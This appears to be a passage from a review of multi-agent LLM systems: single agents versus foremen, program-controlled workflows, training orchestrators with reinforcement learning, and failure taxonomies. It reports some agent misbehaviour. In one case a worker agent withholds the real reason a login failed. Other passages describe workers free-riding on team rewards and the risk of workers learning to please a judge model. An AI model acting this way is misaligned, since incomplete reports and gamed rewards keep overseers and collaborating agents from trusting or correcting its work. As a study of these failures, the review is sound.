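Each task should run several times, because in one example a new fault appeared in only one of two runs. Folding can also remove a useful handover. After one such change, a customer-support agent was faster but answered a question about a delivery date itself when it should have checked with the shipping specialist.

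This advice comes from Anthropic, which also made the most prominent argument for foremen, and it is based on real deployments. But the customers are anonymous, Anthropic gives no scores for the quality gains it describes, and the article promotes the company's own migration kit. Sarkis would still keep workers if a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills, if tasks can run in parallel in contexts that can be discarded afterwards, or if one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions.

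### Broad searches and long jobs

The usual reply to the single-agent view starts from those exceptions. On a broad search, such as the one for company board members, a single agent is slow and may run out of context. Conflicting decisions matter little in such a search because each company's board can be looked up independently.

Long programming jobs are harder to assess. Geng (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, a guest post on OpenHands' own blog, argues that a single agent struggles with accuracy and speed on jobs such as writing a Python library from scratch, which involve dozens of interdependent subtasks and take hours. Geng instead proposes giving agents separate copies of the code and coordinating them through merges and tests. This only partly answers Yan. Tests can detect two changes that break each other, but few would detect a bird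 and a background in different styles.

Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, softens his earlier position. He still thinks that agents writing code in parallel make conflicting choices, and notes that few people have adopted such swarms, but he now recommends designs in which one agent writes and others advise it. In one design, a reviewer examines the finished code and works best without any of the writer's context, although Yan's first principle in 2025 was to share context. The reviewer's short context helps it notice problems, and it can question instructions that the writer followed.

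Devin now also has a foreman, a manager agent that can divide a large task, start other Devins on the pieces and coordinate them. Cognition found that its managers gave overly detailed orders about code they barely knew and assumed that workers shared their context. Workers also didn't pass on discoveries that affected other workers' tasks. Yan had predicted these failures, and he now treats them as problems that prompts and training can reduce. He reports no comparison between a managed group of Devins and a single Devin on the same job.

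Even where many agents clearly help, they may not need a foreman. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. They all had the same prompt and coordinated through a shared forum, and a separate agent decided which findings were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview they found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to one section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. Neither method used a model to divide up the work. About half of the 266 were outside the directories where the independent agents had been told to look, and within those directories the two methods found a similar number per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so running both methods would have found more than either alone.

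### Roles that exist only in the prompt

Where a job seems to need a foreman, the easiest way to create one is to tell an agent it is in charge. Anthropic tried this in the same report, with swarms that each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. The swarms had up to 80 agents, and five Claude models took part. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a forum and a code repository. Under the basic prompt, agents only had to form teams and work together. A second prompt listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. Under a third, one agent was chief executive, and agents that joined after it had to take assignments from it.

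The choice of prompt made little difference. All three prompts produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Changing the model had a much larger effect. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 sets of changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

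A title in a prompt is evidently a weak way to set a role boundary. The chief executive agent had no more access to the repository than the other agents, and Anthropic mentions nothing in the harness that made them wait for assignments or report back. In Cursor's final design, by contrast, an agent's role determined what entered its context, regardless of its title.

The game swarms suggest that naming a leader doesn't by itself produce a division of labour, but they don't prove that roles set by prompt are useless. If every game is bad, the games may not show a modest benefit from better organisation. Anthropic also averaged its coordination measurements over the three prompts, so readers can't tell whether the chief executive reduced the number of conflicts. Lin says prompts mattered a great deal at Cursor, although those were repeatedly revised instructions about how to do the work.

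### A program in charge

If instructions to a model are unreliable, developers can move the foreman's duties out of the model and into a program. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the steps of a job into two kinds. Language models are good at understanding text, writing code and making judgements, which call for reasoning under uncertainty. Repeating a step, choosing a branch and keeping steps in order require only exact execution, which programming languages guarantee. A model samples its output from a probability distribution, so when a harness has a model choose the next step, the order of the steps is also sampled and may be wrong.

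Their example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model in charge may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or start the report too early. A three-line loop in ordinary code fetches each page exactly once and calls the model only for the summaries and the report.

The danger grows with the length of the job. If a model makes each of $n$ decisions correctly with probability $p$, and the decisions are independent, then

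$$\Pr[\text{all } n \text{ decisions correct}] = p^n$$

Eight fetches, eight summaries and a report make 17 decisions. At 99% accuracy per decision, all 17 are right about 84% of the time. With 200 decisions, that falls to about 13%. A better model with 99.9% accuracy gets all 200 right about 82% of the time, which is a large improvement but not a guarantee. This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that can notice and repair mistakes, since a model that skipped the fifth page may realise it when writing the report. Qi and colleagues reply that the repair is itself a sampled decision. They illustrate the failure in the eight-page task with a diagram but don't measure how often current models fail this way.

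The same reasoning applies to rules. An agent's instructions may contain more than twenty, including one that a certain check must run before any file changes. A model may follow most of them but stop following that one by the fifth step. If the program runs the check before allowing the change, the model can't skip it. Limits on each role's tools work the same way. Their drawback, as Neubig's stranded verifier shows, is that code enforces them just as strictly when the developer has misjudged what a role needs.

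Putting the program in charge also changes the context of each model call. Qi and colleagues treat an agent as a function that other functions can call. Suppose function A calls function B, which asks a model to do task C. During C, the model's context contains the full records of A and B. When C ends, B keeps only a one-line summary of it. If B then starts task D, the context for D includes that summary but none of the work behind it. The paper concludes that the length of a context depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps the job has taken. This is a little too strong, because a function that has called a thousand others still accumulates a thousand summaries. A one-line summary is also the kind of handover that Yan warned about. If D depends on a choice that was made during C but never stated, a program in charge will not detect the dependence.

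A program can coordinate workers in place of a foreman model, while models still supply the judgement. To review a large code change, for example, the program starts one agent per modified file, removes duplicate findings, sorts the rest by severity and retries any agent that fails.

The paper's main result comes from OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a computer through its graphical interface. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper's agent completed 86.8% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps. The public leaderboard listed 72.1% for the same model with a limit of 100 steps, and 80.4% for Holo3-35B-A3B, the best competing system in the comparison. The large gain of 14.7 points with the same model suggests that the software around a model matters a lot. But Qi and colleagues took the competing scores from the leaderboard and did not rerun those systems with their own tools and prompts. A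 fair test of the argument would change only what controls the loop. The step counts may not be comparable either, because one step in a programmed agent can involve more than one model call.

### Jobs whose steps nobody can list

A program can only enforce a sequence of steps that somebody has already written down. In the leap-day job, the foreman could write the third brief only after reading the first two reports, and Cursor's complete advance plans ran into the same problem. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to jobs with a known structure, and they don't dispute that a model may be the better foreman for exploratory work such as open-ended research.

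A program in charge can also be more flexible than the eight-page loop suggests. It can prompt a model for the next stage and branch on the answer. For a task such as "explore this code for security issues", the program sets a maximum number of steps and the conditions for stopping, while the model chooses each step. The job stays within those limits, but the model is again sampling the order of the work and can get it wrong in the same way a foreman can.

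In its October advice, Anthropic told companies to remove structures that included fixed reasoning pipelines as well as specialist workers. The case for a single agent therefore conflicts with the case for a program in charge as much as either conflicts with the use of a foreman. Supporters of a single agent expect better models to need less structure, whereas Qi and colleagues expect control decisions sampled from a model to remain unreliable however good models become. The length of the job and the harm a skipped step could do probably matter more than the general principle. For example, a payment sent before its check has run is much harder to correct than a wrong turn in a customer chat.

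A program is most useful for deciding when a job is done, but this is also where it most often needs help. It can keep a job open until the tests pass, however confident a worker's report is. With the leap-day bug, though, the existing tests passed while 1900 was still wrong. A program could have made sure that the verifier ran before the job closed, but somebody still had to decide that the verifier should try the year 1900.

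## The case for training models for their roles

Qi and colleagues expect a model's control decisions to stay unreliable, so they give control to a program. Other researchers would leave the model in charge and train it to make those decisions better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used Anthropic's research system as its example of prompted roles in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Anthropic's prompts specified the roles of particular workers and how many the foreman should start. Epoch AI expected such hard-coded setups to fade away as models learned to start and coordinate workers themselves.

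One argument for training is that it has replaced prompting before. Users of GPT-4 and similar models used to add "let's think step by step" to their prompts, until training made the phrase unnecessary. AI companies keep increasing the computing power they spend on training, and Epoch AI expected some of it to go into teaching models not to get in each other's way and not to start 50 workers for a simple task. Another argument is that a developer writes the prompt before the task exists, while the foreman has the task in its context and can choose the number of workers and the division of work to suit it.

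Epoch AI conceded that multi-agent systems are expensive and offer large gains only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context. It believed most economically valuable tasks split this way but gave no measurement, and Yan would dispute the claim for programming. It also thought major announcements of models trained to coordinate were likely within a year or two, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made one within six months. Claude Code still uses a prompt, however, to keep Opus 5 from delegating too readily.

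### How a foreman learns from a final score

In the simplest form of this training, only the foreman's weights change, and the workers are frozen. One round goes as follows:

1. The foreman receives a problem with a known answer and writes briefs.
2. The frozen workers carry out the briefs and report back.
3. The foreman reads the reports, writes more briefs if it needs to, and gives a final answer.
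4. A program scores that answer.
5. After several runs on the same problem, training makes the foreman's outputs in the better runs more likely and those in the worse runs less likely.

The workers' reports influence the score, but training treats them like the output of any other tool. It changes only the probability of the tokens that the foreman itself wrote:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t \in F_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\right]$$

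Here $\theta$ stands for the foreman's weights and $J$ for the objective, roughly the average score. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems and runs. $G$ is the number of runs on one problem. $F_i$ is the set of positions in run $i$ where the foreman wrote the token, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_{i,t}$ is everything in the foreman's context before it, including reports. $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$ is the probability that the foreman gives to that token. $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how much better run $i$ scored than the other runs on the same problem. If run $i$ has score $R_i$, then

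$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. This version of the advantage comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

Suppose the foreman in the leap-day job makes four attempts. In one, it copies the full calendar rule into the fixing worker's brief, the repair works, and the run scores 1. In the other three, it leaves the rule out, the repair fails, and the runs score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so the successful run has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed run about −0.58. Suppose also that the foreman starts with a 25% probability of including the rule, and that this choice is controlled by a single weight equal to the log-odds of including it. One update with a step size of 1 would raise the probability to about 34%. Real updates are far smaller and affect billions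 of weights.

If all four attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the foreman learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the foreman sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The formula also has no term for the role, so it discourages a foreman from doing the workers' tasks only if doing them lowers the score.

### Two trained foremen

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a foreman with 7 billion weights to direct much larger models. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, the number of the worker assigned to it, and an access list specifying which earlier answers that worker sees. On one programming problem, the Conductor's plan assigned one worker to devise an algorithm and another to write it in Python,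 with the first worker's answer in its context.

The basic Conductor plans and briefs the workers but never reads their reports, because the last worker's output becomes the system's answer. In an extended version, the Conductor can call itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier plan and the latest result, and either accepts the result or writes a new plan.

A plan scores 0 if the harness can't parse it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. Training used 960 problems, 200 updates and two GPUs. Nielsen and colleagues credit the strong workers for this speed. Small models often learn slowly because they rarely succeed by chance, but a clumsy plan can still succeed if GPT-5 carries it out.

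The workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several weaker open models. Over seven tests, the Conductor averaged 77.27% and GPT-5, the best single worker, averaged 74.78%. On three tests with tight limits on the workers' reasoning, the gap was larger, with the Conductor at 61.93% and the best worker at 52.34%. The Conductor's plans averaged three steps, so it used more model calls than a worker answering alone. But it beat workers that had up to five turns to revise their answers, so the extra calls are unlikely to explain the whole gain. A Conductor with 3 billion weights learned to pick the same workers but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to the poorer instructions it gave them.

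*OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a second example, a system in which a planner divides the task, a coordinator assigns the parts, and workers handle web searches, documents, or reasoning and code. To move the system to a new field, a developer adds or replaces workers and keeps the planner.

Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the planner. They first fine-tuned it on 1,599 successful runs they had produced with GPT-4o-mini, then used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of runs on the same question and makes the better run more likely relative to the worse one. This method requires only a judgement of which run was better, not a group average.

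The test was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that can require web searches, file reading and code. With GPT-4o workers, the planner scored 36.36% before training, 41.21% after fine-tuning and 52.73% after preference training. On the hardest questions, fine-tuning lowered its score from 19.23% to 15.38%, and preference training then raised it to 26.92%. No GAIA questions were in the training data, so some of what the planner learned carried over to new tasks. But GPT-4o, a stronger model that was only prompted for the role, scored 60.61% as the planner in the same system, so training closed about two-thirds of the gap.

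### One score for many decisions

A final score doesn't identify the decision that caused it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If the leap-day repair fails, the foreman may have divided the job badly, left a date out of a brief, or written a good brief that the worker failed to follow. The formula lowers the probability of the foreman's tokens in all three cases. It also rewards a careless brief if a capable worker makes up for it. Over enough runs, good briefs should succeed more often than bad ones and the errors should average out, but each run of a multi-agent system takes a lot of compute.

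One remedy is to score intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) does this for a foreman with frozen workers. Someone must define good intermediate work before it can be scored. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) instead separates two of the foreman's decisions using only final outcomes.

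Their foreman, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, first divides the task without any information about the workers. A separate program, the matcher, then estimates how well the available workers could do each part, based on their results on a fixed set of sample tasks. It gives the foreman six numbers per part but no worker names. For each part, the foreman then decides whether to use a single worker, combine several answers, hold a debate, have one worker choose among the others' answers, or have reviewers criticise a first attempt. Finally, the matcher picks the workers.

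During training, the foreman writes $J$ divisions of each task and $k$ collaboration plans for each division. The system runs every plan. If $Q_{j,l}$ is the quality of the result from plan $l$ under division $j$, and $\bar{Q}_j$ is the average quality under that division, the two advantages are

$$A^{\text{dec}}_j = \bar{Q}_j - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j'=1}^{J}\bar{Q}_{j'}, \qquad A^{\text{op}}_{j,l} = R_{j,l} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l'=1}^{k}R_{j,l'}$$

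The first applies only to the tokens that divide the task, and the second only to the tokens that choose the collaboration. $R_{j,l}$ is $Q_{j,l}e^{-\beta c_{j,l}}$, where $c_{j,l}$ is the number of worker calls and $\beta$ sets the penalty for using them. A failed plan scores zero no matter how few worker calls it makes.

Suppose there are two divisions with four plans each, and ignore the cost penalty. Three plans succeed under the first division and one under the second, so the divisions average 0.75 and 0.25. The successful collaboration plan under the second division gets an advantage of 0.75, while the division gets −0.25. If both decisions shared one score, with the mean subtracted in the same way, each would get 0.5 in that successful run. The run would reinforce the worse division, and only the three failed runs would count against it.

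Wu and Lu tested the method on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, planning and web tasks. The pool had six workers with 4 to 14 billion weights each. They also adapted two rival trained foremen, the Conductor and MAS-Orchestra, to this pool. MAS-Orchestra divides the task and chooses the form of collaboration in one step.

| System | Average score (%) | Worker calls per task |
|---|---|---|
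| Best single worker | 39.2 | 1.00 |
| All workers in parallel | 46.0 | 7.00 |
| Untrained 8B foreman | 38.3 | 4.92 |
| Untrained 27B foreman | 36.6 | 4.67 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 6.16 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 49.1 | 5.63 |
| Wu and Lu, both decisions in one step with one score | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Wu and Lu, trained division with one worker per part | 50.4 | 1.68 |
| Wu and Lu, full method | 51.5 | 5.35 |

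Training raised the 8-billion-weight foreman's average by 13.2 points, while replacing it with a larger untrained model didn't help. This is good evidence for training small foremen, but weaker evidence about the strongest models, because the largest untrained foreman in the comparison had only 27 billion weights.

Separate credit raised the average score from 49.6% to 51.9%, more than any other change to the foreman. The cost penalty then reduced calls per task from 7.78 to 5.35 and lowered the average score by 0.4 points. However, in the second-last row of the table, the trained foreman with one worker per part made only 1.68 calls per task and scored only 1.1 points less than the full method. A divided task needs at least two calls, so this foreman left at least 32% of the tasks undivided.

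The Conductor did worse here than running all the workers in parallel, so its earlier success may have depended on workers as strong as GPT-5. When Wu and Lu replaced the pool with four new workers without any retraining, the Conductor scored 40.9%, about the same as the best single worker, while their own system scored 50.2%. Nielsen and colleagues had further trained the Conductor on random subsets of its workers, which prepares it for missing workers but may not prepare it for unfamiliar ones.

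### Kimi K2.5 and the foreman that works alone

Moonshot AI applied this kind of training to Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a foreman that creates workers as needed, without a fixed list of roles. According to Kimi's own announcement, one job can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps.

The workers are frozen earlier versions of the model. Moonshot chose not to train them alongside the foreman because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each worker did. Training both at once can also be unstable. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small workers and moved to larger ones later.

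Even with frozen workers, the foreman can settle into doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. A foreman that hasn't yet learned to delegate may get better results alone, and if it never delegates, it can't improve at it. Moonshot therefore added a reward for starting workers. But this reward invites spurious parallelism, in which the foreman starts many workers without dividing the task in any useful way. A third reward, for subtasks that workers complete, counters this. The full reward for an answer $y$ to a task $x$ is

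$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

where PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting workers, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks and $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two bonuses. Moonshot reduces both to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result counts.

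Moonshot also limits the length of each run in a way that favours useful parallel work. It counts critical steps, which are the foreman's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in each batch:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of stages in the run, $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the foreman takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that worker $i$ takes. If the foreman uses one step to start three workers that need ten steps each, the stage takes 11 critical steps. If it instead gives one worker 28 steps of work and the others one step each, the total work is the same but the stage takes 29 critical steps. Adding workers that have nothing useful to do doesn't reduce the count.

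The training tasks included searches over many independent sources, which a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit. The prompts never told the foreman to use workers. During training, both its accuracy and its use of parallel workers rose.

On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for a single Kimi K2.5 agent. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times faster in wide searches. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent and 74.9% for a single agent whose harness discarded old context. Discarding old context therefore gave a single agent most of the swarm's improvement on BrowseComp. These comparisons also can't separate the benefit of training the foreman from the benefit of having workers.

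Later tests suggest that the training taught Kimi K2.5 to use many workers more reliably than to use them well. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as foremen and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once. It measured speedup by dividing the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it took. On this measure, Kimi K2.5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer workers at once, and Gemini 3 Flash did best with a moderate number. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a related failure in Kimi Code, Moonshot's coding agent. When asked to rebuild a program that highlights log files, the foreman had 17 workers investigate the program's behaviour at once and assigned none to write the code.

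### Training the workers too

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) used their method, M-GRPO, to train separate models for the foreman and the worker, because they think shared weights make it harder for each role to specialise. Both models started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The foreman plans and has a reasoning tool, while the worker searches the web and reads pages.

The foreman's reward is 10% for a valid format and 90% for a correct answer. The worker's reward is 10% for format, 40% for the correctness of the foreman's final answer and 50% for a judge model's rating of the worker's own task. An invalid format scores zero in either role. If the judge's scale runs from 0 to 1, a worker gets 0.6 for either a perfect rating in a run that fails or a rating of 0.2 in a run that succeeds. Hong and colleagues chose this balance because too much weight on the final answer would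 punish good workers for others' mistakes, while too much on the judge's rating could teach workers to please the judge without helping the foreman.

Training both the foreman and the worker also creates a practical problem. One run may call the worker twice and another eleven times, but the training software needs batches of equal size. M-GRPO fixes the number of worker records at eight per run, randomly duplicating records if there are too few and dropping some if there are too many. It calculates the worker's advantage by comparing each record with all the others for the same question.

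On GAIA and two web-search tests, training both the foreman and the worker consistently worked better than training only the foreman. On the training tasks, the pair trained together earned the highest rewards, followed by the pair with a frozen worker and then by a single agent with all the worker's tools. The frozen worker had already had a first stage of training on easy questions, so the comparison tests only whether further training helped it. The single agent trained on 32 graphics processors and the pair on 64, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the roles.

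Hu and colleagues had found much less benefit from training workers. On GAIA, their system scored 45.45% with only the planner trained, 31.51% with only the workers trained, and 46.68% with both trained. Training both yielded about two more correct answers than training only the planner. The two studies used different training methods and training tasks, so they don't settle when a worker is worth training.

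Rewarding workers for the team's result carries the risk of free-riding, in which a worker contributes almost nothing and gets the same credit as the rest. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this among the known failures. M-GRPO's judge rating is one defence. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses another: it trains both roles on complete runs and allocates the team's advantage according to how much each worker's report contributed.

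## Which role causes the failures, and which needs the stronger model

When a run fails, developers usually read its record to identify which role went wrong, so they know which model to fix or replace. This is difficult because a bad brief from the foreman tends to produce a bad report from the worker.

In the leap-day job, the foreman left the trial dates out of the brief, and the worker then made the faulty edit. The foreman is responsible if we blame the earliest mistake, but the worker is responsible if we blame whoever made the faulty edit. Rerunning the job with one step corrected is a better test, but models vary from run to run, so a second attempt may succeed by luck.

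*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes a real case of this kind. A foreman told a worker to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The worker opened the app's documentation, which required a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it told the foreman only that the credentials were wrong. The foreman didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues label this as a worker withholding information, but note that the foreman also failed to seek clarification.

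Some failures involve no faulty worker. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a test of how well models manage workers, scores only the foreman's combined answer, so a foreman that accurately passes on correct reports can still fail. Other failures have little to do with either role's judgement. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model must list the agents to recruit in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, formatting errors made up 53% of the wrong outputs on one set of questions and 57% on another. A foreman that misformats the list has made a mistake, but a harness with better error handling might have repaired it.

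### The taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues

Cemri and colleagues built the best-known catalogue of these failures. Six experts read 150 traces (full records of runs) from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and the experts started without a list of failures to look for. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in three rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

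OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its labels agreed with those of the human experts with a kappa of 0.77, and it found about 77% of the failures they had marked. The table gives each category's share of the failures and its three most common modes.

| Category | Share | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
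| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These figures can't show whether foremen or workers cause more failures, because the categories don't separate the two roles. Either one can repeat a step or guess instead of asking. The shares also depend on the mix of systems. In a sample with 30 traces from each system, they were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

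Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how a system is organised rather than from the limits of its models. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, a product officer could end a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% rise in the success rate with the same model, GPT-4o. However, the choice of model also affected the number of failures attributed to design. MetaGPT, which also imitates a company, had 39% fewer of these failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

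These percentages are a poor guide to how often a current foreman or worker fails. Most of the traces come from GPT-4-series models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and 200 come from CodeLlama-7B, a small model that was weak even at the time. ChatDev and MetaGPT supply 760 of the 1,642 traces, and both follow a set order of work among fixed job titles, so no foreman divides the task during the run.

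Later work points to other limits. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that developers can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 modes it is likely to show. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, allows several labels per failure because several causes may interact. *DCFA* (2026), a paper on tracing failures to their causes, still describes why and how these systems fail as a research gap.

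### Why the foreman gets most of the blame

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned failures to roles. They built four systems, one each for in-depth research, coding, web browsing and answering questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o was the foreman in all four, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as workers. Annotators classified each failure by hand, attributing planning and routing errors to the foreman and tool-use errors to the workers.

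On average, the foreman caused 67.7% of the failures and the workers 32.3% (the paper's introduction gives 32.4%). The foreman's share was highest in the document system, at 79.0%, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports or chose poor retrieval strategies. The workers' share was highest in web browsing, at 36.2%, where they ran into invalid image addresses and unexpected page content.

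The labels favour the finding that foremen cause twice as many failures as workers. The scheme has no obvious category for a worker that uses its tools correctly but misreads its brief. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a foreman often makes up for a worker's error by rearranging the job. This adds to the foreman's load, and if the foreman later loses track, it counts as the foreman's failure. They offer this as a partial explanation for the two-to-one split. In describing the labelling, they give neither the number of failures nor how often the annotators agreed.

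A role can also cause most of the failures and still prevent many others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much extra work coordination failures created relative to a single agent: a factor of 17.2 when a system simply joined the workers' outputs together and 4.4 when a foreman coordinated them. The factors for failed tasks were only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the extra-work factor didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other measures of coordination.

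Zhu and colleagues also propose an explanation of how foremen break down. In the runs they examined, the foreman sometimes noticed a worker's error and rearranged the tasks, but then lost track of the job and went into a loop or stopped early. To measure this loss of direction, they use the entropy of the foreman's choice of its next worker. If $p_i(t)$ is the probability that it picks worker $i$ at time $t$, then

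$$\bar{H}(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(t)\log_2 p_i(t)$$

With seven workers, the entropy is 0 if the foreman is certain and about 2.81 bits if it considers all seven equally likely. Zhu and colleagues model its course over a job as

$$\bar{H}(t) = A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t + \phi) + \beta\ln(t+1) + H_0$$

The first term represents the foreman switching between possible approaches. $A$ is the size of the initial swings, $\omega$ their frequency, $\phi$ their starting point and $\gamma$ the rate at which they die away. The second term grows as reports accumulate in the foreman's context, and $\beta$ measures how sensitive the model is to the growing context. $H_0$ is a constant level of uncertainty. On this account, a job goes wrong when the accumulated context raises the foreman's uncertainty faster than progress on the task lowers it.

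They fitted the curve to six models running synthetic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest $\beta$, at 0.87, and its accuracy was still 40% to 55% at the third and fourth steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 1.37, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 22% at the second step. This fits the theory, but the formula has six adjustable numbers and the fit covers only six steps, so many other explanations could match the curve. The fitted numbers are also hard to take literally, since GPT-4.1's $A$ is 8.42, three times the largest entropy possible with seven workers.

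The experiment in which they replaced the workers' outputs with correct evidence is more informative than the curve. $A$ fell from 3.16 to 0.49 and $\beta$ from 0.47 to 0.16, so much of the foreman's uncertainty came from the reports it was reading. Failures attributed to the foreman losing track of the task may therefore result from the workers' poor output.

### Faults planted on purpose

Another way to avoid arguments about blame is to cause the failure deliberately. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted five kinds of fault, drawn loosely from Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, in a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. The faults were a failed tool, an ambiguous instruction, misleading material in the context, conflicting results from workers, and acting too early. A run counted as a recovery if its final number was correct.

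They ran each fault 30 times per model. For Sonnet 4.6, they also presented the same arithmetic as a loan application passing through four officers. The table gives recovery rates as percentages.

| Planted fault | Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.6, loan | Opus 4.8, arithmetic | Haiku 4.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
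| Misleading context | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicting results | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Acting too early | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tool failed, the model calculated the sum itself. After an ambiguous instruction, the kind of mistake a foreman makes, it had to guess the intended operation and usually guessed wrong. A stronger model did not help. Opus recovered from ambiguity less often than Haiku, although the difference was only three runs, with 30 runs per model.

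Chen and colleagues also compared policies for handling each step. On the four faults other than the failed tool, a fixed route, a keyword rule and automatic retries each recovered 8% of runs, and retrying only repeated the error. A model that chose the route itself recovered 83%, but it had received the correct value from the previous step. In a larger repeat, the model recovered 67% of runs with that value and 8% without it, so the improvement came from the added information.

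Chen and colleagues chose which faults to test, so their rates measure how often models recover from each fault, not how often it arises. The faults that models never recover from may be much rarer than the ones they always survive. The test also didn't separate the foreman from the workers, because one Claude agent carried out the whole chain. Some of the zero recovery rates were almost guaranteed by the test's design, because a wrong number will pass into every later step if nothing in the context contradicts it.

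### A strong foreman with a cheap worker

If most failures start with the foreman, a developer should get more from a better foreman than from better workers. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested part of this idea with ManagerWorker, a system for fixing bugs. The foreman is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the worker is GPT-5-mini, a much cheaper model. The foreman reads and writes only text, because in early trials a foreman with access to the files did worse. The job runs in five phases:

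1. The foreman reads the bug report and writes two or three exploration tasks.
2. Workers carry them out in parallel and report in plain language.
3. The foreman asks for more exploration or writes a plan with exact code changes. After three rounds it must write the plan.
4. A worker changes the code, with some freedom to adapt the plan.
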